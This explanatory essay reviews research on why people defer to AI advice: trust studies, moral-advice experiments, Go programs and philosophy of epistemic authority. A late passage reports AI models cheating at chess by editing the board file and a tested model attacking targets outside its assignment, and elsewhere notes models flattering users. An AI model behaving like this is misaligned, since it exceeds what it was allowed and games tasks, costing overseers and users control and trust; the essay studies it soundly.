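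In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often avoided it, even when it did better than a human forecaster. By contrast, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people gave an estimate more weight if they thought an algorithm had produced it.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) review this research in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* and conclude that people's reliance on AI depends partly on what they think machines should judge. But the algorithms in the older studies mostly produced numbers, while large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary sentences. People can therefore form opinions of a model's mind much as they do of one another's.

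### Seeming to think and seeming to feel

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 people how capable a language model was of consciousness and other mental states. The participants then made a series of decisions, which they could revise after seeing a model's advice. Those who rated the model as more intelligent were much more inclined to take the advice, while those who thought it more capable of experiences such as emotions were less inclined to. The researchers also found strong evidence against the idea that people who think a model is conscious follow its advice more.

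The researchers measured these beliefs without trying to change them, so the study shows a correlation. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year and found it usually right has good reason both to call it intelligent and to follow its advice. Enthusiasm for new technology could produce the same pattern. Participants rated the model before they saw its advice, so that advice can't have caused the ratings, but their earlier experience of chatbots could have.

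In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's beliefs about language models. They randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch either no video or one of three short videos presenting the models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much the models had each of 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities, such as reasoning, from about 4.5 to 5.0, and ratings of emotional capacities from about 1.6 to 2.1.

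Nine months later, the researchers showed the same videos to 604 other people, who also answered eight difficult factual questions. Each question had two possible answers and came with a response from "Theta", a fictional AI system. If people defer to AI systems because they seem to have more of a mind, those who had watched the companion video should have agreed with Theta more often. They agreed 77% of the time, compared with 75% for the machine video, 74% for the tool video and 76% for no video. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

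This is evidence against a large effect, but seeming intelligent could still matter. The video raised ratings of cognitive capacities by only half a point. It also raised ratings of feeling. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, ratings of thinking and feeling had opposite relationships with advice-taking, so the two effects could have cancelled out. A better test would make a model seem more intelligent without making it seem more capable of feeling.

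People also revise their opinion of a system as they use it. Among participants who had watched the companion video, those who had already worked through Theta's answers rated the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.4, compared with 5.8 for those who hadn't. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, which may have lowered the ratings.

### Moral advice with good, bad and no reasons

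In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied why people follow a language model's moral advice. They used everyday dilemmas, like that of a man who agrees to sell an old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. In all three experiments, people in the UK marked what the person facing the dilemma should do on a 100-point scale from a selfish option to a generous one.

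In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, had written all of it, but some participants believed it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Believing that the adviser was the philosopher rather than the model made no detectable difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

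The second experiment let 490 people find out how good their adviser was. They typed in two problems and read the replies from "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to give some participants useful advice and others useless advice. For example, it told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plant. After one more sample of its advice, everyone read sensible advice from AdviceAI on a dilemma they had already answered, then answered it again.

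Participants noticed the difference in quality. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the useful version's first two answers at 38 and the useless version's at −33. But the model's record didn't detectably change its influence. After adjusting for people's first answers, selfish and generous advice moved their answers 24 points apart when it came from the useful version and 29 points apart when it came from the useless one. Given the margin of error, a bad record could have reduced the model's influence by about 5 points at most, and may not have reduced it at all.

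The third experiment varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its advice. All 663 participants used the helpful version, which then recommended the selfish option. One group got the reasons from the earlier experiments, and another got no reasons, only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma. The rest got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

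| Reasons for the selfish option | Average movement towards it |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | about 10 points |
| No reasons | 7 points |
| Absurd reasons | −7 points |

The researchers report an average of 8.4 for the first two groups together, which implies about 10 for good reasons if the groups were the same size. Good reasons may have helped slightly, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Absurd reasons had the opposite effect, which the researchers hadn't predicted, so this finding needs replication.

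What people said about their own thinking didn't match what they did. Those who were given good reasons agreed more strongly that the reasons had made them rethink, but they moved hardly any further than those who were given none.

### Rank, information or neither?

Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer to a model one answer at a time. They suspect that people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it unless something is obviously wrong.

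This doesn't look like deference to rank. People thought more highly of the philosopher than of the model but gave his advice no more weight, and few probably thought highly of AdviceAI after the potted plants. It also isn't typical of people who defer to get information, because people who want to be right should care about an adviser's record.

Participants could have had a reason to disregard AdviceAI's failures at practical problems, since an adviser can be bad at office politics and still be right about a moral question such as a promise to an uncle. The group with the useless version also raised its rating of AdviceAI's quality from −33 to about 1 after reading the sensible moral advice. They may have treated this advice as better evidence than the earlier answers.

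If deference means giving a judgement weight because of who made it, people may not be deferring when advice influences them equally whoever gives it. Someone wavering about the laptop might find the selfish option easier to choose once anyone has endorsed it. The experiments had no group that got the same recommendation from a source nobody could respect, such as a coin toss. If a coin toss swayed people just as much, the model's apparent intelligence would not explain its influence.

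The comparison between good reasons and none also has a problem, because the neutral summary already included the main reason for selling the laptop online. It said that the uncle had offered $200 and that the laptop could sell for $300 online. The "good reasons" mostly described what someone could do with another $100, which added little because participants could work that out for themselves.

Explanations seem to matter more when people don't know the facts. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment by Rebholz, Koop and Hütter (2024), in which people made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT. Some saw only its number, some also saw an explanation, and others could ask for one. People gave the advice more weight when they saw an explanation or could ask for one, but less when the explanation suggested the advice might be poor.

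On average, participants in that experiment gave ChatGPT's estimate more weight than their own, whereas in most studies of advice people move less than halfway towards the advice. They probably believed that ChatGPT knew more than they did, and they adjusted when they saw signs that it didn't. This behavior is much closer to deference for information than anything in the laptop experiments.

There is little evidence that AI systems have rank of their own. Kevin McKee and colleagues (2024), whose work Yasseri and colleagues review, had people play a game with AI partners and found that they preferred partners that seemed warm and competent, a preference that the partners' performance didn't fully explain. But people can prefer a partner without deferring to it. An AI system can more easily gain authority from the position it is given. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may respond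 differently to the same system depending on whether it is labelled "assistant", "adviser" or "manager". A clerk whose employer requires him to follow software's recommendations may also do so without thinking the software intelligent.

### When an AI system wins the argument

In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results concern persuasion by argument, which is different from deference.

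Deferring to a system and being persuaded by its arguments are hard to separate in practice because most arguments contain claims that the listener can't check. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) describes experiments with nearly 77,000 people. The most persuasive models tended to be those that made the most factual claims, and methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A listener who accepts an invented statistic has deferred to the system on that point, even if he worked out for himself what followed from it.

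Researchers could measure the two separately by giving all participants the same AI-written arguments and telling half the participants that a human expert wrote them. Landes and colleagues did something like this in their first experiment and found no effect of the label. But the advice they used, about laptops and birthday parties, contained few facts that readers had to take on trust. The label might matter more for claims about crime rates or a drug's side effects.

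### What it costs to follow wrong advice

Half of Theta's answers in the experiment by Chen and colleagues were wrong. Participants agreed with about 80% of the wrong answers and 71% of the correct ones, although this difference could be due to chance. These rates imply that participants got about 45% of the questions right, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Some of that agreement wasn't deference. Participants didn't answer the questions before seeing Theta's responses, so nobody knows how often Theta changed their minds. One question was whether the human brain is smaller or bigger than it was 100,000 years ago. It is smaller, but many people would presumably say "bigger" without any help. The researchers think mistaken beliefs like this may explain why wrong answers attracted so much agreement.

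Participants were better at noticing contradictions than mistakes. They agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers but only 62% of the contradictory ones. Among people who had watched the video about machines, agreement with contradictory answers was 57%. Reminding people how a language model works may therefore make them read its answers more carefully, even if it doesn't make them rely on it less overall.

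In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, let some of them consult an AI assistant, and secretly controlled whether the assistant answered correctly. In their first experiment, access to the assistant raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 points when the assistant was wrong.

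If the assistant is right with probability a, the average gain in percentage points is

25a − 15(1 − a) = 40a − 15

This is above zero whenever a is more than 0.375, so on these figures, someone facing such puzzles would benefit from an assistant that was right only 40% of the time. Following advice can be a sensible policy even if the advice is sometimes wrong, just as it would be sensible to follow the surgeon even if she were occasionally mistaken.

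But the participants could have avoided many of these mistakes by checking the assistant's answers. Like the maths groups that accepted the first answer anyone proposed, they had puzzles they could often have solved with a few minutes' thought. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after it had misled them, which would give them less reason to look for mistakes.

### Turning to a machine because people disappoint

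People might defer to AI because they think poorly of the human alternatives rather than highly of the machine. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) presented 55 students at a Colombian university with 30 situations, ranging from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge. For each situation, the students chose one of five guides: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, another student, an adult or a priest.

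Students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%. In one group of nine mostly factual situations, they chose AI 74% of the time, but they generally preferred people for emotional and moral questions. The researchers examined three situations in which AI was the favourite and found that students who had reported less trust in priests, adults and other students were more likely to choose it.

The results don't fully support the title's claim. The researchers measured trust and choices only once, so they can't show that distrust of people came first. The design also produces part of the result, because someone who distrusts adults and priests has to choose from the remaining options and may pick the chatbot without trusting it much.

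The predictions were weak as well. Given one student who chose AI in a particular situation and one who didn't, the statistical model would correctly identify the one who chose AI between 54% and 63% of the time. The researchers also report an "average precision" of about 0.87, but that measure is naturally high when most people make the same choice, as they did here.

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used automated methods to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026). They looked for "authority projection", in which a user treats the model as a definitive authority. They found severe cases in about one conversation in 3,900, or fewer than 400 in the whole sample.

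Some of these users called the model "Master", which is about as close as anyone comes to deferring to an AI system's rank. A few may have been playing a game, and the transcripts don't show whether users did what the model told them. The low rate covers only severe cases, so deference could still be common. A user who asks which antihistamine causes less drowsiness and buys the one the model names has deferred to it, but this isn't a severe case.

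### Does visible reasoning invite deference?

Many AI systems now show users something that looks like thinking. A reasoning model generates text, known as a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. The user may see this text, a summary of it or a label such as "analysing". Generating a chain of thought helps the model reach better answers, but several studies have found that the text doesn't always reflect how the model arrived at them.

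Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that displays of reasoning help make an AI system seem worth deferring to. A line such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" makes the system seem to think, and people hand difficult decisions only to things that seem able to make them. Seeming to think isn't enough, however, since people wouldn't trust everyone who can think to calculate a drug dose. On this account, people defer because they also believe the system is more expert, accurate or intelligent than they are. Computers already have a reputation for precision, and displayed reasoning adds an appearance of understanding.

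The paper reports no new experiment and acknowledges that showing a chain of thought won't necessarily increase deference. Its claim that people defer to perceived superiority fits the results of Colombatto and colleagues, in which ratings of intelligence were associated with taking advice but ratings of experience weren't. That study didn't vary how much reasoning participants saw, though, so it can't show that displaying reasoning makes a system seem more intelligent.

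Most of the measurements that Lack and colleagues cite concern other kinds of explanation. Yifan Ding and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted a language model's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Trust fell when people checked the citations. In a study of medical AI, some participants who saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts decided that "the model must know something I don't". Sperber's guru effect works in much the same way.

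Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people from deferring too readily. Lack and colleagues describe experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which lay people became more inclined to follow the AI uncritically when they saw a language model's explanations. Experienced doctors were better at resisting its wrong advice. The meaningless equation likewise did not impress readers with scientific or medical training.

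Fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check its sources. They may be deferring to the AI, but someone who only wants a simple fact, such as a chemist's closing time, has no reason to click.

Lack and colleagues recommend against asking models to give users reasons for their answers. The evidence doesn't yet justify such a strong recommendation. Theta's users were much less likely to agree with an answer when its explanation contradicted it, and they couldn't have noticed the contradiction if Theta had only said "yes" or "no". Seeing a model's reasoning might make people more trusting when it reads well and more suspicious when it doesn't. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same answers, some of them wrong, and randomly varying whether people also see a chain of thought.

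### From one success to the next task

Lack and colleagues also worry that people who see a system do one thing well will trust it with things it can't do. They call this a "fallacy of composition". In their example, a doctor who sees a system detect pneumonia on chest scans might trust it to spot rarer diseases or to read scans from a different kind of patient.

The same inference about people is weak but not foolish, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found a similar pattern in 591 language models, where those that did well on one of 12 tests tended to do well on the rest.

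This helps someone choose between models, but it doesn't help the surgeon's friend decide whether to follow a model or his surgeon. Suppose every model is better than doctors at reading chest scans but worse at choosing heart valves. Models' scores on the two tasks could still be correlated, with the best model at scans also the best at valves, but he would do badly to take even that model's advice on his operation. He would need to know how models compare with surgeons at choosing valves.

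A 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues shows how uneven a model's ability can be. The researchers gave 758 management consultants business tasks, with or without GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. On a task that the researchers had designed to be beyond the model's ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't.

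Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks AI can do and tasks it can't a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Newer models can do many things that GPT-4 couldn't, but their users still have to find out where the boundary lies.

The study of consultants doesn't show that early success misled anyone, because different people did the two kinds of task. To test for over-generalising, researchers would have to let people watch a system succeed at one task and then measure how much they trusted it on another. The experiment with the potted plants came close to testing the reverse, and a system's failures at practical advice didn't reduce its influence on moral questions. If people judge each answer separately, success at one task might not increase their trust on another either, though they may generalise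 more readily from success than from failure.

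## What changes when the adviser is more capable than any expert

Suppose an AI system chose heart valves better than any surgeon. The reasoning that led the surgeon's friend to trust her over himself would now lead him to trust the system over her. But people learned to defer to other people, who have limited time, care about their own standing and have much in common with those they advise. Nobody has run an experiment comparing human advisers with a system that outperforms them all, so much of the comparison is inference.

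### Nobody has to court a chatbot

The information-goods theory holds that people show respect to skilled individuals in exchange for access to them. A young forager had to be agreeable to the best hunter because the hunter could take only a few learners along. A chatbot can answer a million people at once, and users don't have to win its favor. If the theory is right, they have no reason to show it respect in exchange for access, and we should expect people to defer to AI systems mainly for information. This fits with there being little evidence that these systems have social rank of their own.

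The adviser now tends to flatter the person seeking advice, rather than the other way around. A hunter who can't force anyone to stay benefits from being pleasant, and a company selling subscriptions has a similar reason to make its chatbot pleasant. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) challenged the answers of 14 language models and found that 85% of the replies validated the user, for example with an apology or praise.

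Courting could return if access became scarce. A company that kept its best system for a few customers would control something that others needed, which would give the company, rather than the system, a basis for dominance.

People may still copy an AI system's habits along with its advice, as learners do with a hunter. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) found that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some speakers may just have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped write.

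The effect on rivalry is harder to predict. If people discount advice because taking it means admitting that a colleague knows better, they might find a machine's advice easier to accept. Yet participants in the dot experiment discounted artificial advisers too. Levelling is also hard to apply to machines, because the insults that may keep a Kalahari hunter humble wouldn't make a chatbot less influential. To limit its influence, people would have to restrain the company that runs it or the colleagues who gain from using it.

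### The same adviser for everyone

Second-order cues should work for AI systems much as they do for surgeons. If heart surgeons use a system to plan their own relatives' operations, patients have some evidence that it is good. The number of users is a weaker cue, since people may use a system because it's free or came with their phone.

Even professionals can endorse an AI system more strongly than the evidence supports. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies that claimed AI had outperformed clinicians. Only a tiny fraction of those studies had a design that could support the claim. A hospital that buys a system because other hospitals did might be relying on a reputation that began with one flawed comparison.

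Separate human experts make separate mistakes, at least some of the time. Suppose three friends each ask a different doctor the same yes-or-no question, every doctor is right 90% of the time, and the doctors' errors are independent. If the friends go with the majority, they will be right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Now suppose all three ask one AI system that is right 95% of the time and gives everyone the same answer. They will be right 95% of the time, and comparing answers won't help them. The system is more accurate than any one of the doctors but less accurate than the three together. It would need to be right more than 97.2% of the time to beat them.

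A person who uses only the system is still better off than one who asks a single doctor, so nobody has a reason to stop using it. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) found a related problem in a mathematical model of hiring, where firms that all adopt the same algorithm can make worse choices overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

### An adviser anyone can follow

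In his models, Simonton limits the influence of very intelligent people by assuming that others can't understand them. A language model can explain a heart valve to a cardiologist, a plumber and a nine-year-old, and can try again when the first explanation fails. If these explanations work, the comprehension penalty disappears, leaving only Simonton's first model, in which more intelligence never reduces influence.

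This is a guess, because Simonton wrote about people and nobody has tested his curve on AI systems. Some ideas may also be hard to simplify. Jäger notes that an expert who is too far ahead can be of little use to a beginner, because her reasoning relies on background knowledge the beginner lacks. A simple explanation might leave out the part that matters, so the listener would think he understood the conclusion when he was taking it on trust.

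### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had an adviser better than any of them for about a decade. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators but turned out to be very good. AlphaGo had calculated that a human player would choose that move about once in 10,000 times.

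In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a modern program to compare each move's chances of winning with those of the move the program would have chosen. Players made significantly better moves once programs had overtaken them at the game. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these became more closely associated with good play.

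Sukwoong Choi and colleagues (2025) studied 749,190 moves from the years around the release of such programs. Players' choices became closer to the programs' suggestions, especially early in the game, and younger players improved most.

Some of this was probably memorising. Opening positions recur, so a player can learn the program's replies by heart and score well when a program marks his moves, whether or not he understands them. But he can't consult the program during a tournament, so when his opponent does something unexpected, he has to find the next move himself. He will struggle if he doesn't understand the purpose of his previous move.

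An earlier study by Shin, Jin Kim and Minkyung Kim (2021) suggests that the professionals wanted reasons, since their moves improved when they could see how a program had reached its choices, rather than only which moves it had played. Publicly available programs showed them the continuations the program had analysed and its estimate of who was winning in each. The professionals could check these by playing them out on a board, so they may have been deferring less than it seems.

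Go also makes it unusually easy to know whom to follow. Every game has a winner, and a program can play thousands of games in a few days, so people can judge it by its record without relying on its fame. The surgeon's friend can't judge advice this way, because he will have one operation and will never find out how he would have done with the other valve.

Even an adviser with such a record can make mistakes that a much weaker player could see. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by surrounding a large group of KataGo's stones while KataGo played on as if they were safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15. He said that a human opponent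 would have spotted it easily. The same attack worked against other leading programs, so a player who asked several of them for a second opinion might have got the same mistake from each.

### Should its judgement replace one's own?

Zagzebski's case for preemption relies on track records, so it ought to be strongest for the adviser with the best record. Someone who follows her view can keep his own reasons in mind, but should no longer base his belief on them.

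Suppose the surgeon's friend has to choose between two valves. Before he knows anything, each is equally likely to be the right one. His own hunches are right 60% of the time, the adviser is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. If they agree, the probability that the adviser is right is

0.6a / [0.6a + 0.4(1 − a)]

and if they disagree it is

0.4a / [0.4a + 0.6(1 − a)]

| Adviser's accuracy | Probability the adviser is right if they agree | If they disagree |
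|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| 95% | 96.6% | 92.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.93% | 99.85% |

He should choose the adviser's valve in every case, so Zagzebski is right about what he should do, but his hunch still affects how sure he should be. Katherine Dormandy, whose argument Jäger reports, objects to preemption on these grounds. She argues that an authority's opinion and an independent reason on the same side support a belief better than the opinion alone. If the adviser is 80% accurate, a disagreement might be worth a second consultation, but at 99.9% it hardly matters.

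Deferring is harder to justify when a person has more than a hunch and may know something the adviser doesn't. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed him without knowing whether the instructor had considered his own reasons for choosing the greater height. A person using an AI system can type in his reasons and ask again, which partly answers the objection, provided he knows which of his reasons are relevant.

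Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, but a man looks up at a clear sky and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann (2020), who defend preemption, say that the question is no longer within her field of authority, because his eyes are as good a test as her methods. Jäger replies that she would then lose her authority on the question even if he saw the comet, which can't be right. It seems simpler to say that she is still an authority and that he has excellent evidence against her prediction. Anyone watching KataGo's stones being surrounded is in the same position as the man.

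Jäger's own objection, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) and again in his later chapter, concerns what people want from an authority. A good teacher wants pupils to see which of their reasons were sound and where they went wrong, which they can't do if they set those reasons aside and adopt her conclusion. Go professionals would presumably agree, since they have to choose the next move themselves. The surgeon's friend has less need to understand valves and might be content just to get the right one.

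In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Jennifer Lackey (2016) rejects any general rule, whether it is always to replace one's own reasons with an authority's or always to combine the two. That seems sensible, since someone with no views on a question has nothing to add. Jäger accepts that replacement may be appropriate when a layperson is clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable.

### Lange's four exceptions

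Lange thinks preemption is riskier with AI than with people. Users can't usually follow how a system reached its answer, and its track record may lead them to assume it has already considered everything they know. A human expert facing a question beyond her expertise may hesitate or contradict herself, but Lange says AI systems lack such clear signs of failure.

He would have people defer by default to a system that has earned it, but hold back when the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or when the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly hasn't considered.

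These exceptions are harder to use when the system is better than every expert. No human is then comparably reliable, so the surgeon's disagreement wouldn't count under the third exception. Another AI system's disagreement would, but systems with similar training may make similar mistakes and agree when they shouldn't. People also can't notice that an error recurs unless they can recognise it as an error.

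Lange also hopes that asking professionals to look out for exceptions will keep them in practice. Skills can indeed fade when AI helps with the work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. But even a doctor told to look out for exceptions will get little practice at catching errors if her system is wrong only once in a thousand cases.

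Few current systems meet Lange's standards for deference by default. Some medical imaging systems come close, because they do one narrow job that researchers have tested in clinics, and doctors can query odd results. A chatbot that answers questions about heart valves, pensions and the weather would have to meet those standards separately for each subject.

### Can a machine be an authority at all?

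Philosophers usually say that an authority must know or understand more than the people who consult it. Many also think language models have no beliefs, and so can't know or understand anything. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald accepts that this conflicts with how people use the models, and proposes changing the definition of an authority. According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald holds that deferring to a system means treating its outputs as evidence strong enough to settle what one believes. This is reasonable if the outputs are reliably connected to the truth.

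Mizrahi objects that language models are "bullshit machines", which produce text without regard for whether it's true, and that they can't take responsibility for what they produce. The first objection would also rule out thermometers, which have no regard for the truth either but which Zagzebski counts as authorities, according to Baril's review. The patient's interest is in how often the output is right.

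The second objection is better. A surgeon who gives reckless advice can lose her licence, which gives her patients some reason to believe she has been careful. They don't have that reason with a model, unless they can hold the company that made it to account instead.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, and oppose the idea that people could be obliged to rely on a system because it predicts accurately. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, thinks redefining authority does little to settle the important questions. He would reason about AI systems as if they were human witnesses, while remembering where the comparison fails. The surgeon's friend probably doesn't need to decide what counts as an "authority", since all of these philosophers would still have to explain when he should take the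 advice.

### Able, but to what end?

Jäger's fullest definition of an authority requires her to be "able, and prepared" to help. Lange adopts this definition, but his four exceptions are mainly about whether a system gets things right. He suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than people because they operate without social or economic pressures, but the companies that build them do face such pressures. A chatbot whose owner earned a commission on one brand of valve could give bad advice about valves however much it knew about them.

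Baril sets out Zagzebski's argument for trusting other people's sincerity. I naturally tell the truth unless I have some special reason not to. Other people are basically like me, so I have some reason to expect the same of them. The argument is much weaker for an AI system, because it is doubtful that the system is like me. It was trained to produce sentences like mine, and it could do that without being like me in any other way.

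More ability can't make up for this. Suppose the friend is 95% sure that a system is set up to help him, and that otherwise it would steer him to the wrong valve whenever it could tell which one that was. If it identifies the right valve 99% of the time, his chance of getting that valve is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941

Raising the system's accuracy to 99.9% brings this to 0.949, and even perfect accuracy couldn't bring it above 0.95. If the system is hostile, greater capability makes it more likely to mislead him.

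Recent results show that a more capable AI model does not always behave better. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score in July 2025, on an earlier version of the test, was about 5%. The Next Web reported in the same month as QbitAI that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

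In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told models to win against a strong chess program. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 often cheated without further prompting, for example by trying to alter the file that recorded the position of the pieces. GPT-4o cheated only after the researchers told it that normal play wouldn't work.

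These tests gave models tasks to carry out, and a model that cheats at chess won't necessarily give bad advice about valves. The tests also don't show anything like malice, since a system can overstep because its training rewarded finishing the job. But nobody could have predicted the cheating from an exam score. A user who sees a system do brilliant mathematics and infers that it will do only what he asks is making a bigger leap than the guests who asked a surgeon about pensions.

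### Telling a model it's wrong

People often test an adviser by objecting. If the surgeon gives way at once, her friend will wonder how sure she was. Alnasser and colleagues studied how language models respond to objections. They wrote 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history, let each model answer, and then replied with a ready-made challenge. Some challenges disputed a fact ("That's completely false"), while others asked for the grounds of a claim or questioned the model's right to give advice. With different wordings, this produced 32,340 replies.

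| What the model did with its original claim | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Kept it | 65.0% |
| Modified it | 18.4% |
| Abandoned it | 15.1% |
| Replaced it with another | 1.5% |

An apology was a poor sign that a reply had dropped the original claim. About a third of the replies contained an apology, and 59% of those kept the claim, so a user who takes an apology as an admission of error will often be mistaken. Of the replies without an apology, 68% kept the claim. Apologies appeared in 23% of replies to mild challenges and 42% of replies to strong ones.

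On factual questions, the models were usually right to keep their claim, because about 96% of their first answers were correct and the challenges contained no new evidence. But with so few wrong answers, the study can't show whether models give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Unless they do, a user can't learn anything about whether an answer is right by objecting and seeing the model keep it.

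When giving advice, the models often referred users to someone else. They did so in 57% of replies to challenges about health advice and 49% about legal advice, but only about 14% for politics, where there is no obvious professional to consult. Referring users to a doctor is sensible as long as doctors know more than the model. A system that outperformed every doctor would be referring users to a worse adviser, though perhaps one better able to observe the patient.

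GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Across models, the rate didn't follow capability, so there's no particular reason to expect a more capable model to handle disagreement better. Another language model labelled all the replies, and two human experts using the same scheme agreed on what had happened to the claim only 69% of the time, so the finer distinctions are rough. Each conversation also ended after one challenge, and a real user might have kept arguing.

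### Keeping deference in proportion

Some ways of making people less credulous towards AI have worked in experiments. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would make meals healthier, with help from a simulated AI. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. These obstacles made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than explanations alone did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most, so a company competing for subscribers has little reason to adopt them.

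Admitting doubt can also help. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been chance. Expressing doubt is useful only if the system does it more often when it's wrong.

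Both experiments used questions that people could answer or look up. When the adviser is far more capable than anyone else, it may be better to ask it for something that others can check without matching its ability. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A mathematician can accept a verified proof without trusting the system's ability or its aims, but she still has to check that it proves the statement she cares about.
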